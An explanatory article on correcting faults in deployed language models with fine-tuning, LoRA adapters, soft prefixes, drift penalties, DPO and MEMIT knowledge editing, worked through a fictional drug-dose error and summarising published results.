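# Fixing deployed language models with adapters and fine-tuned patches

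## What is a patch for a language model?

A patch for a language model is a small stored change that corrects a fault in a released model without training a new one. A fault here is a repeated failure, such as a false answer to a factual question or harmful advice that the model gives whenever someone asks in a certain way. The released model is called the base model. The patch is usually a file of numbers, often well under a hundredth of the base model's size, and the developer can test, ship and withdraw it separately.

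The word "patch" comes from software, where a patch replaces a few faulty lines of a program. A language model has no such lines to replace, which causes much of the difficulty in patching one.

### How a model arrives at an answer

Suppose a hospital's chat assistant says the maximum adult dose of talvoxine, a fictional drug, is 400 mg a day. The correct maximum is 40 mg.

A language model computes how probable each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. The pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each token becomes a vector, that is, a list of numbers. In the smaller version of Olmo 3, an openly released model with about seven billion weights, the list is 4,096 numbers long and passes through 32 layers, according to *Olmo 3* (2025). Each layer multiplies the vectors by matrices of weights, the numbers that training has set, and combines information from different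 positions in the text. A last matrix turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function, which *Vocabulary Expansion of Large Language Models via Kullback-Leibler-Based Self-Distillation* (2025) sets out, converts the scores s into probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The software then picks a token, often at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the computation again.

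Suppose the text so far is "The maximum daily dose of talvoxine for an adult is", and the only likely next tokens are "400", with a score of 3, and the correct answer, "40", with a score of 2. Softmax gives "400" a probability of 73% and "40" a probability of 27%, so the assistant is right about one time in four. To make "40" 99% probable, a patch has to raise its score relative to "400" so that it is about 4.6 points higher instead of one point lower. Every patch to a model's behaviour makes shifts like this in some contexts, and preferably in no others.

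Usually nobody can tell which weights caused the model to answer 400. A model's behavior comes from training, which adjusts billions of weights until the outputs are good, rather than from instructions written by developers. In an ordinary network, most neurons seem to perform many distinct functions, as OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains. A weight that helps to produce the wrong dose probably also helps with other numbers, other drugs and subjects unrelated to medicine.

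Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020), in *Editable Neural Networks*, measured the side effects of edits to an image classifier with an error rate of 6.3%. In each of 1,000 separate edits, they forced it to give one chosen image a randomly chosen label. With plain gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce an error, a single edit changed the error rate on the whole test set by an average of 3.8 percentage points. A better update rule, confined to one part of the network, reduced the average change to 1.77 points. The size of the side effects therefore depends a good deal on how one makes the edit.

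A fault can also come from the interaction of parts that each work as intended. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku that makes it decline to answer by default, and a second one that switches off the refusal when the question concerns something familiar. Sometimes the second mechanism switches off the refusal because a name is familiar, even though the model has no other information about it, and the model makes up an answer. If the talvoxine fault were of this kind, there might be no stored "400" to correct.

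Faults may still have a location. OpenAI found small, complete circuits for simple tasks, such as closing a Python string with the right type of quotation mark, but it had trained those models with the vast majority of their weights forced to zero. For ordinary models, Anthropic reported in March 2025 that tracing a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort and captured a fraction of the computation. That is too slow and incomplete to be the normal way of fixing faults.

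### Fine-tuning, adapters and soft prefixes

Developers therefore train a correction instead of writing one. In fine-tuning, they train the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. They supply questions with the answers they want, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so each corrected copy is as large as the original model. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion weights, each copy took up 350 GB.

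An adapter avoids this. It is a small set of added trainable weights, and the base model's own weights stay fixed while the adapter trains. Early adapters were extra layers between the existing ones, and they slowed the model down, because each layer has to wait for the one before it. On GPT-2 medium, a much smaller model, with one short input at a time, they added 21 to 30% to the running time in measurements by Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. Their own design, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, has become the most widely used adapter. It leaves the layers as they are and adds a correction to a weight matrix W:

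W′ = W + (α/r)BA

B is a tall, thin matrix and A is a short, wide one. Their shared inner dimension r is the rank, and α is a constant that scales the correction. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the patched model initially behaves exactly like the base model.

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the size that fits the smaller Olmo 3, has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, A has 16 rows of 4,096 numbers and B has 4,096 rows of 16, so each has 65,536 weights. Together they have 131,072, or 0.78% as many as the original matrix. A developer who adapts two such matrices in each of 32 layers trains about 8.4 million weights, or about 0.12% of a seven-billion-weight model. At two bytes per weight, the patch takes up about 17 MB.

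The saving limits which corrections a patch can make. Each row of A measures how strongly the incoming vector points in one direction, and the matching column of B is added to the output in proportion to that measurement. At rank 16, each matrix has sixteen such row-column pairs, and the patch can only make corrections that combine them. Hu and colleagues guessed that the changes needed to adapt a model have low rank, and for the tasks they tried on GPT-3, a rank of one or two was sufficient in matrices whose full rank was 12,288. Those tasks were things like summarising conversations and turning questions into database queries, not correcting faults, so the result does not settle what rank a patch needs.

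A soft prefix is smaller still. It consists of trained vectors that the software places before the user's input, and it changes none of the model's weights. It acts somewhat like a written instruction placed before the input, except that the vectors need not correspond to real words. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, used prefixes of 50 vectors to reduce toxic and biased output. For Llama-2-7B, this added 0.003% to the number of parameters. They report that a prefix needs about 200 times fewer parameters than a LoRA adapter for comparable gains in safety, but acknowledge that adapters can achieve more in absolute terms because they change the computation inside the layers. A prefix also takes up some of the space available for the input, though 50 positions is not much.

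Another method is model editing, in which the developer directly changes selected weights of the base model so that it gives new answers to particular questions.

### Keeping an adapter separate or folding it in

Developers can keep a LoRA adapter separate or merge it into the model's weights. If the adapter is separate, the software computes Wx and (α/r)BAx for each input vector x and adds them. To merge it, the developer computes W′ = W + (α/r)BA once and stores it in place of W. Both methods give the same outputs apart from rounding, but the merged model has the original shape and runs at the original speed on ordinary software.

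Separate adapters require some extra computation but are easier to manage. One copy of the base model can stay in memory while small adapter files are swapped in and out for different customers. Hu and colleagues estimated that storing 100 adapted versions of GPT-3 would take 354 GB with separate adapters, against 35 TB as full copies. Folding an adapter into the base model's weights suits cases where everyone uses the same model, because it makes requests that need different adapters awkward to serve in the same batch.

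An operator can remove a separate adapter by no longer loading it. An adapter that has been folded into the model's weights can be removed by subtracting (α/r)BA, provided that someone has kept A and B. If the developer has fine-tuned the model further since folding in the adapter, the subtraction produces a model that has never been tested. Folding several adapters into one set of weights is called merging, which has its own methods and problems.

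### Four tests of a good patch

Sinitsin and colleagues wanted an edit to produce the desired answer reliably, be local (affect other answers as little as possible), and take little computation. A patch for a deployed model also has to work when users phrase things differently, and it has to last. These requirements suggest four tests: a good patch corrects the reported cases, corrects similar cases, leaves other behaviour alone, and survives later changes to the model.

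For talvoxine, the reported cases are the exact questions in the complaints. The developer should ask each one many times, because the model samples its answers at random. A patch that raises the probability of "40" from 27% to 90% will probably pass a single trial, but one answer in ten will still be wrong, most likely by a factor of ten.

Similar cases are harder to list. A nurse may ask in Spanish, misspell the drug's name, or want to know how many 20 mg tablets a patient can take in a day (two). "Is 300 mg too much?" contains neither of the numbers in the complaint. The developer has to put these cases in a held-out test, made of questions not used in training. Otherwise, a patch that has only memorised sentences will pass. *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights* (Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) reports a somewhat encouraging result for CLIP, a model that matches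 pictures to descriptions. CLIP classified a cat as a dog when the picture included a note with the word "dog". The researchers trained a patch on artificial images with wrong words added by computer. Accuracy on real photographs of labelled objects rose by 41 percentage points, although the patch's training had not included those kinds of object.

A patch should also leave unrelated answers unchanged. The model must still give 400 mg as the maximum for any other drug where that is correct. A careless patch could make the model say "40 mg" about any medicine, or attach an overdose warning to a question about cough sweets, and still score perfectly on questions about talvoxine. A regression is a case that the model handled correctly before a change and handles wrongly after it. *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches* (Murty, Manning and colleagues, 2022) has a good example of the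 boundary between cases a patch should affect and cases it should not. A model that rates restaurant reviews has to treat "The tacos were the bomb" as praise, but not a report that the authorities found a bomb in the restaurant. Fine-tuning on reviews that mostly use the slang sense can teach the model the shortcut that "bomb" is always positive.

Setting the boundary sometimes requires knowledge of the subject. For example, someone with medical knowledge must decide whether the correction for adults should also change the model's answer about children before anyone can score the patch on that case.

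It takes time to learn whether a patch will keep working. Three months on, the developer adds a patch against rude replies and another for a second drug, and has to ask the talvoxine questions again. Ilharco and colleagues found that successive rounds of fine-tuning can make a model worse overall. They fine-tuned a small version of CLIP on nine tasks, one after another, and measured a combined score that gives equal weight to the nine new tasks and to ImageNet, a standard image test the model already did well on. The score ended 4.6 points below that of the unpatched model. When they moved the weights part of the way back after each round, the same sequence produced a gain of 11 points. The facts can also change. If a regulator lowers the maximum dose of talvoxine to 30 mg, the patch itself becomes the source of the fault, and the developer will want to be able to find and remove it.

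### Other remedies

A patch is rarely the only option, and often not the quickest. The hospital could state the correct dose in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. This takes minutes, but the list of such corrections grows and the model may not follow it consistently. Arif and colleagues found that the instruction "Generate safe responses" reduced toxicity only marginally, though that is a weak instruction. Murty and colleagues placed specific corrections in front of the input. Accuracy rose from 50% to 69% where the correction applied, but the model also changed its answer in over a third of the cases where it should not have. Their model dated from 2019 and followed instructions far less well than current chat models do, so those figures are more useful as a warning about side effects than as an estimate for current models.

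Filters check a model's inputs or outputs, and could block any reply that puts talvoxine next to a number above 40. They are easy to understand but brittle, since a reply of "ten of the 40 mg tablets" would get through. With retrieval, the system looks up the drug's leaflet and gives the text to the model along with the question. Editing the document then corrects the answer, as long as the search finds the right page and the model follows it.

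Rolling back to an earlier version of the model helps only if that version lacked the fault, and it loses every improvement made since. Retraining with better data can change the model most deeply, but it is the slowest and most expensive option. Arif and colleagues put the usual pace of major releases in 2025 at one or two a year. These fixes can be combined, and a sensible hospital would fix the prompt the same afternoon and ask for a patch afterwards.

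### Where the comparison with software came from

Researchers were using the word "patch" before chat assistants existed. *Towards Neural Network Patching* (2018) describes a detector that predicts when an existing classifier will err. Those cases go to a small patch network, which takes its input from one of the classifier's inner layers. In 2020, Sinitsin and colleagues wrote about patching a model's mistakes.

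Machine learning researcher Colin Raffel developed the full analogy in *A Call to Build Models Like We Build Open-Source Software* (December 2021). He complained that popular models stayed frozen from release until a better one replaced them, while the programming language Python had received thousands of fixes from its users. Training was too expensive for most people to take part; one estimate put the cost for GPT-3 at $4.6 million. He proposed that a community maintain models with the tools programmers already have: small patches, automated tests before anyone accepts a patch, ways to merge the work of different contributors, and version numbers. A "patch release" would alter a small subset of the weights and guarantee no significant loss of performance on the tasks the model supports, which is close to the locality requirement. *Git-Theta* (2023) implemented part of this proposal as an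 extension of the version control program Git that tracks changes to weights.

Ilharco and colleagues, who credit software development for the term "patch", provided early evidence that a model can be patched. Their method fine-tunes the model on a task it does badly, then takes a weighted average of the old and new weights. On nine such tasks, including recognising traffic signs, patching one task at a time raised accuracy by 15 to 60 percentage points, while accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than one. Correcting a single wrong dose is a much narrower goal than improving a whole task, so the result may not apply to it.

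The analogy is weakest when patches are combined. Programmers get a warning when two people have changed the same line, but no tool gives a warning if one adapter's correction cancels another's. This can happen because adapters that are active together add their corrections to the same vectors. Raffel expected that updates to different adapters would not conflict, which is right in the programmer's sense, since each adapter has its own weights.

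Work by a group that includes Raffel has also weakened the hope of a shared stock of ready-made parts. In *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, Liu, Je and colleagues (2026) collected 958 adapters that users had published for Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct and combined them to try to improve the model on 62 tasks. The combinations could beat the base model, but they offered little benefit over a new adapter trained on the same hundred or so examples, and adapters filled with random numbers worked about as well as the real ones. Reuse did help when the pool held adapters made for closely related tasks. Nearly all of these results concern added skills, so they are stronger evidence against reusing strangers' adapters at random than against a developer patching its own model.

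## How is a patch made from a reported fault?

To patch the talvoxine fault, the developer has to turn the hospital's complaint into training examples and train on them. The training may take only minutes, and the steps before and after it require most of the judgement.

### Reproducing the fault and setting its limits

The developer first repeats the reported question many times, using the hospital's system prompt and sampling settings. This gives a failure rate to compare the patch against. It may also show that the model is not at fault. If the assistant says 400 mg only when the search step supplies an outdated leaflet, someone should correct the leaflet.

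When testing a patch, it helps to count right answers as well as wrong ones. Yang and Lo (2024), in *Hotfixing Large Language Models for Code*, sampled ten completions per test prompt from code-generating models and counted how many contained a known bug and how many contained the known fix. When they trained a model only to make the buggy code less probable, it produced neither the bugs nor the fixes, because it had stopped writing meaningful code.

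The developer then decides how wide the correction should be. A narrow patch changes the maximum adult dose of talvoxine and whatever follows from it, such as the number of tablets. A much wider one makes the assistant refer every dosing question to the drug's leaflet. That would also prevent errors nobody has reported yet, but the assistant would become less useful for drugs whose doses it already gives correctly. The width depends on the training examples, not on a setting in the training software, so the developer has to include examples of both what should change and what should stay the same. The first kind asks about talvoxine in many wordings and gives the new answer. The second asks about a similarly named drug whose maximum really is 400 mg and gives the model's current answer.

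### Writing the examples

For a single drug, a pharmacist can write the desired responses by hand. For broader faults, developers often take responses from a better model and discard the bad ones. Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026), in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, did this for a 120-billion-weight version of NVIDIA's Nemotron-3.5 that, as a coding agent, sometimes repeated a failed step or declared a task finished too early. They collected 1,590 runs of a stronger model on 489 programming tasks, keeping only those with correct work.

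A patch trained on another model's text can learn more than the correction. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) deals with cases in which a model picks up a bias from a biased model's text. Sandha and colleagues limited what an agent copied from a stronger model by training it only on that model's actions, not its reasoning. The actions were the commands the stronger model issued and the points at which it stopped, and they made up fewer than 6% of the tokens.

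The developer also needs prompts for which the model's answers should not change. A sample of the assistant's ordinary traffic is the natural choice, and nobody has to write answers for it because the base model's current answers are the targets.

### Choosing layers and rank

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025) is the most useful guide to these choices. The lab trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 and compared them with full fine-tuning, testing each method at a range of learning rates. On small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, LoRA learned as much from each example as full fine-tuning and predicted the data equally well by the end of training, while using slightly more than two-thirds of the computation.

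This parity depends on which layers the adapter modifies and on the learning rate. Hu and colleagues had recommended adapting only the attention matrices, which combine information from different positions in the text, and many developers followed them. Thinking Machines Lab got much better results from adapting the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately and hold most of the weights. Attention-only adapters did worse even with as many trainable weights. The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so a developer who reuses the full fine-tuning rate may wrongly conclude that LoRA performs poorly.

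LoRA learns more slowly when the training data contain more information than the adapter can hold, and this slowdown starts sooner at low rank. In some settings, large batches, where the software averages over many examples before each adjustment, also harm LoRA's performance more than that of full fine-tuning. Raising the rank does not reduce this harm.

A single patch should rarely reach the adapter's capacity limit. Thinking Machines Lab cites an estimate that networks can store two bits per weight, and puts typical training text at about one bit per token. At those rates, the rank-16 adapter described earlier, with 8.4 million weights, could hold nearly 17 million bits. A thousand talvoxine examples of 200 tokens each would contain about 200,000 bits. Sandha and colleagues cite evidence that higher rank and longer training make a model forget more of its earlier abilities, which is a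 reason not to choose a larger adapter just to be safe.

*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a similar result for changes in behaviour. Across 18 models and four traits, LoRA produced an average gain of 0.442, and training without the rank limit produced 0.437. Both comparisons concern how well a model learns something new. A patch's effect on everything else the model does matters at least as much, and depends largely on the training objective.

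### Training with a drift penalty

Supervised fine-tuning makes a desired response y to a question x more probable. The developer can add a second term that penalises changes elsewhere:

L = −mean over C of log π(y|x) + λ · mean over U of KL(π₀(·|x) ‖ π(·|x))

C is the set of corrections and U is the set of unrelated prompts. The patched model's probabilities are π, the base model's are π₀, and λ sets the price of drift. Training makes L as small as it can. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

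KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(z) log(P(z)/Q(z))

The sum runs over the possible next tokens z, and it is zero when the two distributions are the same.

For talvoxine, the base model gives "40" a probability of 27%, so the first term starts at −log 0.27, or 1.31. At 99% it would be 0.01. Suppose the base model also answers a question about another drug with the correct "400" 90% of the time and with something else 10% of the time. If the patch lowers the correct answer to 60%, the KL for that prompt is 0.23. With λ at 1, this adds less to the loss than the 1.30 that the correction removes, so the patch still lowers the total. With λ at 10, it adds 2.3 and the total rises, so training has to correct the talvoxine answer without changing the one about the other drug.

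Developers use different versions of the penalty. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) keeps the same two-part form but swaps the distributions inside the KL, so it mainly penalises new answers that the base model would almost never have given. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* makes the penalty heaviest early in training. Sandha and colleagues penalise the average drift over a whole run of the agent, because the probabilities of individual tokens in their model fluctuate for numerical reasons.

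*APO* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning for models that handle both images and text, found that models trained without the penalty mostly did better on the reasoning tasks they were trained on, but did worse on general benchmarks than models trained with it.

In *Safe Error Correction for Language Models* (Kishore, 2026), a LoRA adapter trained on a small Gemma model's errors raised the model's score on a 60-question exam from 12% to 83% but lowered its accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 62.5% to 32%. A separate module that adjusted only the final token scores, trained with a drift penalty, reached 53% on the exam and left the MMLU score unchanged. Kishore mentions no drift penalty for the LoRA run, so the MMLU drop may come from the missing penalty rather than from LoRA. All 60 exam questions were also in the training data, so the exam scores partly measure memorization.

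### An early test: hotfixing code models

Yang and Lo borrowed the word "hotfix", which means a quick repair that hides a critical symptom until a full repair is ready. Their two models, CodeGen-350M and CodeGen-2B (350 million and two billion weights), had learned simple one-line bugs from public code and kept producing them after the original programmers had fixed them. Yang and Lo took 16,899 pairs of buggy and fixed code and held back a tenth for testing.

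The loss has three terms. One makes the fixed code more probable, and a KL term limits drift. The third is the ratio G/(G + B), where G is the prediction loss on the fixed code and B is the loss on the buggy code. The ratio falls as the buggy code becomes less probable, but it can't go below zero, so pushing that probability down without limit does little to reduce the loss. This avoids the collapse that occurred when training simply penalised bugs.

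With LoRA, the smaller model's buggy completions fell from 2,943 to 1,639, and its fixed completions rose from 1,829 to 3,811. The larger model improved about as much. Training on only the corrected code reduced the smaller model's buggy completions by 38%, compared with 11% for ordinary fine-tuning on whole examples. A soft prefix of 20 vectors did worse than LoRA and reduced the smaller model's fixed completions by 19%.

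The hotfix had modest side effects. The larger model solved 32.9% of 164 programming problems before the hotfix, 30.4% after it, and 31.1% when the training loss included the drift penalty. Yang and Lo found no statistically significant difference between the original models and those trained with the penalty, although 164 problems are too few to rule out a small decline. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose by about 30% in both models even with the penalty. Yang and Lo measured it on code written by a larger CodeGen model, as a stand-in for the original training data.

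A second hotfix taught the models to write a placeholder instead of email addresses memorised from training data. It needed 640 examples and, for the smaller model, five minutes of training. The number of addresses per output fell from 0.0859 to 0.0006. This fault is easier to correct than a bug because the same placeholder works in every case. The patch file for the larger model was 13.9 MB, while the model itself was 5.69 GB.

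Yang and Lo suggested that the same method could teach models about changes to software libraries. *CODESYNC* (2025) compared five ways of updating five open models for such changes, including LoRA fine-tuning and a method that trains models on pairs of new and outdated code.

### Direct preference optimisation

That method is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. Each of its examples has a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. Arif and colleagues use this loss:

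L = −mean log σ(β [log(π(y_w|x)/π₀(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x)/π₀(y_l|x))])

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the preferred response and y_l is the rejected response. As before, π is the patched model and π₀ is the base model. The function σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^−u) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly a given change counts. The mean is over all pairs. The bracket compares how much the patch has changed the probability of the preferred response, relative to the base model, with how much it has changed that of the rejected response.

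Before training, the patch changes nothing, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose the patch raises "40" from 27% to 90% and lowers "400" from 73% to 10%. The bracket is then 3.19, and with β at 0.1 the loss is 0.55. A bad patch might instead cut "400" to 1% but also lower "40" to 20%, so that the assistant says something else 79% of the time. The bracket is then 3.99 and the loss is 0.51, lower than for the good patch. The DPO loss falls as the gap between the two responses widens, and a model can widen the gap without becoming more likely to give the right answer. It therefore helps to fine-tune on good responses first.

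DPO's formula uses the base model only on the prompts in the preference pairs, so DPO does not replace a drift penalty on unrelated prompts.

### A worked case: safety policy patching

Arif and colleagues imagine a vendor whose customers run an older model on their own machines. The vendor has a safer model but cannot ship it, perhaps for licensing reasons. It can still use the safer model's answers to train a soft prefix for the old one. For Llama-2-7B, the prefix consists of 50 vectors, or 204,800 numbers in total.

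To reduce toxic language, they started the prefix from the vectors for "You are a helpful assistant. Generate safe responses." This worked much better than starting from random numbers. They first fine-tuned the prefix on the safer model's answers, then trained it with DPO. For the DPO data, they drew 25 responses to each prompt from each model and scored them for toxicity from 0 to 1. The preferred response was the safer model's least toxic one, as long as it scored 0.5 or lower. The rejected response came from the old model and scored at least 0.3 higher than the preferred one. The process used 1,079 examples and about 1.7 hours of GPU time.

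Both stages were necessary. After fine-tuning alone, the prefix favoured the safe response in only about half the pairs. DPO alone reduced toxicity but made the text much less fluent, a failure that is possible under the arithmetic above.

They tested toxicity on 120 held-out prompts, with 25 continuations each, and counted a prompt as a failure if any of the 25 was toxic. For gender bias they measured the share of sentences with a gendered word such as "he" or "her". For harmful requests they counted unsafe answers to 320 prompts. Lower is better throughout:

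| Fault | Model | Unpatched | Written instruction | Patched | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Llama-2-7B | 99.2% | 83.1% | 12.5% | 46.7% |
| Toxicity | Llama-3-8B | 98.3% | 89.1% | 45.8% | 35.8% |
| Toxicity | Aya-23-8B | 96.7% | 90.3% | 12.5% | 16.7% |
| Gendered sentences | Llama-2-7B | 29% | 28% | 1% | 0% |
| Gendered sentences | Vicuna-7B | 31% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Gendered sentences | Vicuna-13B | 33% | 32% | 0% | 0% |
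| Harmful requests | Gemma-2-9B | 68.0% | 40.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful requests | Mistral-7B | 70.0% | 57.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful requests | Llama-3-8B | 68.0% | 28.1% | 0% | 0% |

The toxicity results are impressive, but their exact size is doubtful because elsewhere in the same paper, the rate for the patched Llama-2 is 18.3% in one test and 43% in another. The reduction carried over to a second set of prompts, where Llama-2's rate fell from 84.2% to 5.8%. MMLU scores barely changed for the two Llama models, but Aya-23's fell from 49.4% to 44.0%.

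The bias results look worse on a closer reading. The paper includes two sample outputs from the patched Vicuna-7B, one about a friend who likes grey and one about a friend who likes collecting. Both continue with almost the same stock paragraph about someone "very social and outgoing". The patch has removed the gendered words and apparently much of the connection to the prompt. On Vicuna-13B, patching hardly changed the underlying preference between male and female words, which fell from 0.45 to 0.43 on a scale where zero means no preference.

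A model that refused everything would also score a perfect 0% on harmful requests. Arif and colleagues did not test whether the patched models still answered harmless questions that merely sound dangerous, so the scores give little evidence of how broadly the patches made the models refuse.

A rank-16 LoRA adapter trained on the same toxicity data reduced Llama-2's toxicity score by 73%, compared with 69% for the prefix. A rank-1 adapter also reduced it by 69%. The adapters slowed the model by 22 to 24%, and the prefix slowed it by 2.5%. The prefix would lose much of this speed advantage if the developer folded the adapter into the model's weights.

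All these models date from 2023 and 2024 and are far weaker than current ones. They were also easy to improve, because the models in the toxicity test had no safety training and the researchers had first tuned those used for the harmful requests to be more compliant. These results give no reason to expect drops this large in a current assistant with one stubborn fault.

The paper calls the patches composable, but Arif and colleagues got poor results when they combined them. Averaging the toxicity and bias prefixes for Llama-2 returned the toxic rate to 100%. Training a second prefix behind the first gave a rate of 83%, compared with 43% for the toxicity prefix alone in the same test.

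### Packaging the result

A finished patch consists of the trained weights and a record of the exact base model they belong to. If the developer merges a LoRA adapter into the base model's weights before release, rounding can erase most of the adapter's changes.

Released models often store weights in a 16-bit format called BF16, in which the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. If an adapter adds 0.003 to a weight of 1, the sum rounds back to 1 and the correction is lost. Sandha and colleagues found that the typical change in their adapter was 1.5% of the gap between adjacent BF16 values. When they merged the adapter into the model, 2.6% of the adapted weights changed, and the merged update was about a third of its intended size. In a more compressed release of the same model, 93% of the update was lost.

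A larger update would survive rounding better, but it would also be more likely to disturb other behaviour. They instead rounded the weights at every training step and computed the loss on the rounded model, so that training optimised the part of the update that survives. They tested this on 89 command-line tasks for agents. An ordinary merged adapter barely changed the share of tasks solved, from 63.3% to 63.5%, while the adapter trained on rounded weights raised it to 69.1%. No score on the six tests of general abilities fell by more than 0.4 points. The paper's headline gain of 8.4 points is larger because it is measured from NVIDIA's own figure for the unpatched model, 60.7%.

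A separate adapter can also fail. On a smaller model of the same family, rounding in the serving software roughly halved a separate adapter's strength. With an earlier adapter for the large model, the software skipped 80 of the matrices it was supposed to correct. Neither the merging nor the skipped matrices produced an error message, so the developer has to repeat the talvoxine questions on the model exactly as the hospital will run it.

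## Can a patch correct false facts and hallucinations?

A patch can usually replace one wrong answer with the right one. It is much worse at changing the other answers that depend on the same fact, and training a model on facts it has never learned can make it wrong about facts it had right. Guessing is a separate problem, and correcting it tends to eliminate some right answers too.

### Three faults behind one wrong answer

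If the hospital's assistant gives a wrong dose, the model may have learned a wrong or outdated figure. It may also have learned none, for example because the drug came on the market after training ended. In that case, the model guessed when it could have answered "I don't know", which would have done little harm. Correcting this tendency to guess would help with every drug the model has not learned about, while supplying the missing dose corrects only one answer.

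Asking the same question many times helps tell these faults apart. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) sorted facts by how often Google's PaLM 2-S model could produce them. They asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples, and each time took the most probable answer and 16 random samples. A fact counted as unknown if none of the 170 answers was correct, and as weakly known if the correct answer appeared only among the random samples. By that standard the talvoxine dose is weakly known, because the most probable answer is 400 mg but the correct one, 40 mg, appears about a quarter of the time. If a drug were missing from the training data, the answers would probably vary from sample to sample and all be wrong.

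### Replacing a wrong fact

Model editing is the most direct way to replace a fact. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, a method that can change thousands of facts in one operation.

To decide which layers to change, they took 501 true statements that GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, completed correctly. They added noise to the vectors for each statement's subject, which made the model worse at completing the statement. Then they restored the original vectors one position and one layer at a time to see which brought back the right answer. Feed-forward layers 3 to 8 mattered most, at the last token of the subject's name. The choice of layers depends on the model. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) used layers 5 to 10 for a LLaMA model.

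MEMIT treats the output matrix W of each of these layers as a kind of lookup table. The incoming vector k, or key, encodes the subject, and the outgoing vector m encodes what the layer has stored about it. Meng and colleagues assume that training has already made W the best fit to all the old pairs, in the sense of least squares. The edited matrix should fit the old pairs and the new ones together:

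W₁ = the W that minimises Σ_old ‖Wk − m‖² + Σ_new ‖Wk − m‖²

This problem has an exact solution. The change to the matrix is

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

K₁ holds the new keys as its columns, and R holds the differences between the layer's desired and current outputs. C₀ summarises the old keys. Nobody has a list of them, so MEMIT estimates C₀ by averaging kkᵀ over a sample of ordinary text and multiplying by a constant, typically 15,000. A larger constant protects old facts more.

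The formula is easier to read for a single fact with key k and gap r. The edit then changes the layer's output for any incoming vector x by

r · (kᵀC₀⁻¹x) / (1 + kᵀC₀⁻¹k)

For the edited subject, x equals k. If kᵀC₀⁻¹k is 4, the layer makes 4/5 of the change the editor wanted, and if it is 0.25, only 1/5. This value is large when ordinary text rarely produces keys like k, so there is little to protect. For an unrelated subject, the numerator is close to zero and the output hardly moves. Locality fails when another drug's key resembles talvoxine's, because that drug then receives part of talvoxine's correction.

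The editor still has to find the target outputs. MEMIT uses gradient descent to find a vector that, when placed at layer 8, makes the model give the new answer after various opening texts. It then edits layers 3 to 8 in order. Layer 3 makes a sixth of the change, layer 4 makes a fifth of what remains, and so on. For one fact, the change to each matrix has rank one, so a developer can store the edit in the same form as a small LoRA adapter.

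Meng and colleagues tested MEMIT by inserting 10,000 statements at once. They used false statements because a model cannot already have learned them. They counted an edit as successful if the new answer became more probable than the old one, and measured generalisation by applying the same test to rephrased questions. To measure locality, they checked that the true answer to questions about similar subjects was still more probable than the inserted one.

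| GPT-J after 10,000 edits | Success | Rephrased questions | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 15.2% | 17.7% | 83.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4% | 77.0% | 46.9% |
| MEMIT | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% |

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three columns, so it is low if any one of them is low. MEMIT scores 85.8 and fine-tuning scores 67.6, and the fine-tuned model also stopped writing usable text.

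The definition of success is lenient, since a patch that raised "40" to 51% for talvoxine and left "400" at 49% would count as a complete success. A second test used 10,000 true facts and required the new answer to be the most probable of all. MEMIT achieved this for 96.7% of the original questions and 89.7% of the rephrased ones, while accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 27.0% to 26.6%. However, developers rarely have 10,000 corrections ready at once, and *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that accuracy on neighbouring facts declines continuously when MEMIT edits are made one at a time.

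### The consequences of one edit

Suppose that Halden Foods, a fictional company, replaces its chief executive, Maria Lindt, with Omar Reyes. An editor changes the model's completion of "The chief executive of Halden Foods is" to "Omar Reyes". A person who learned this would also answer many other questions differently, but a MEMIT edit does not even cover the same fact in reverse. Meng and colleagues note that "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" need separate edits.

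Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) called these further changes ripple effects in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. They built a set of several thousand edits with six kinds of follow-up question. They counted only successful edits and only follow-up questions that the unedited model had the knowledge to answer. The scores below are for MEMIT on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, averaged over their three groups of facts. The Halden questions illustrate each kind of follow-up.

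| Follow-up question | Correct answer after the edit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs Halden Foods plc? (another name for the subject) | Omar Reyes | 98% |
| Who else is on the board? (after adding one member) | The existing members | 73% |
| Where is Halden Foods based? | The same city as before | 39% |
| Who runs the company that makes Halden Oats? | Omar Reyes | 39% |
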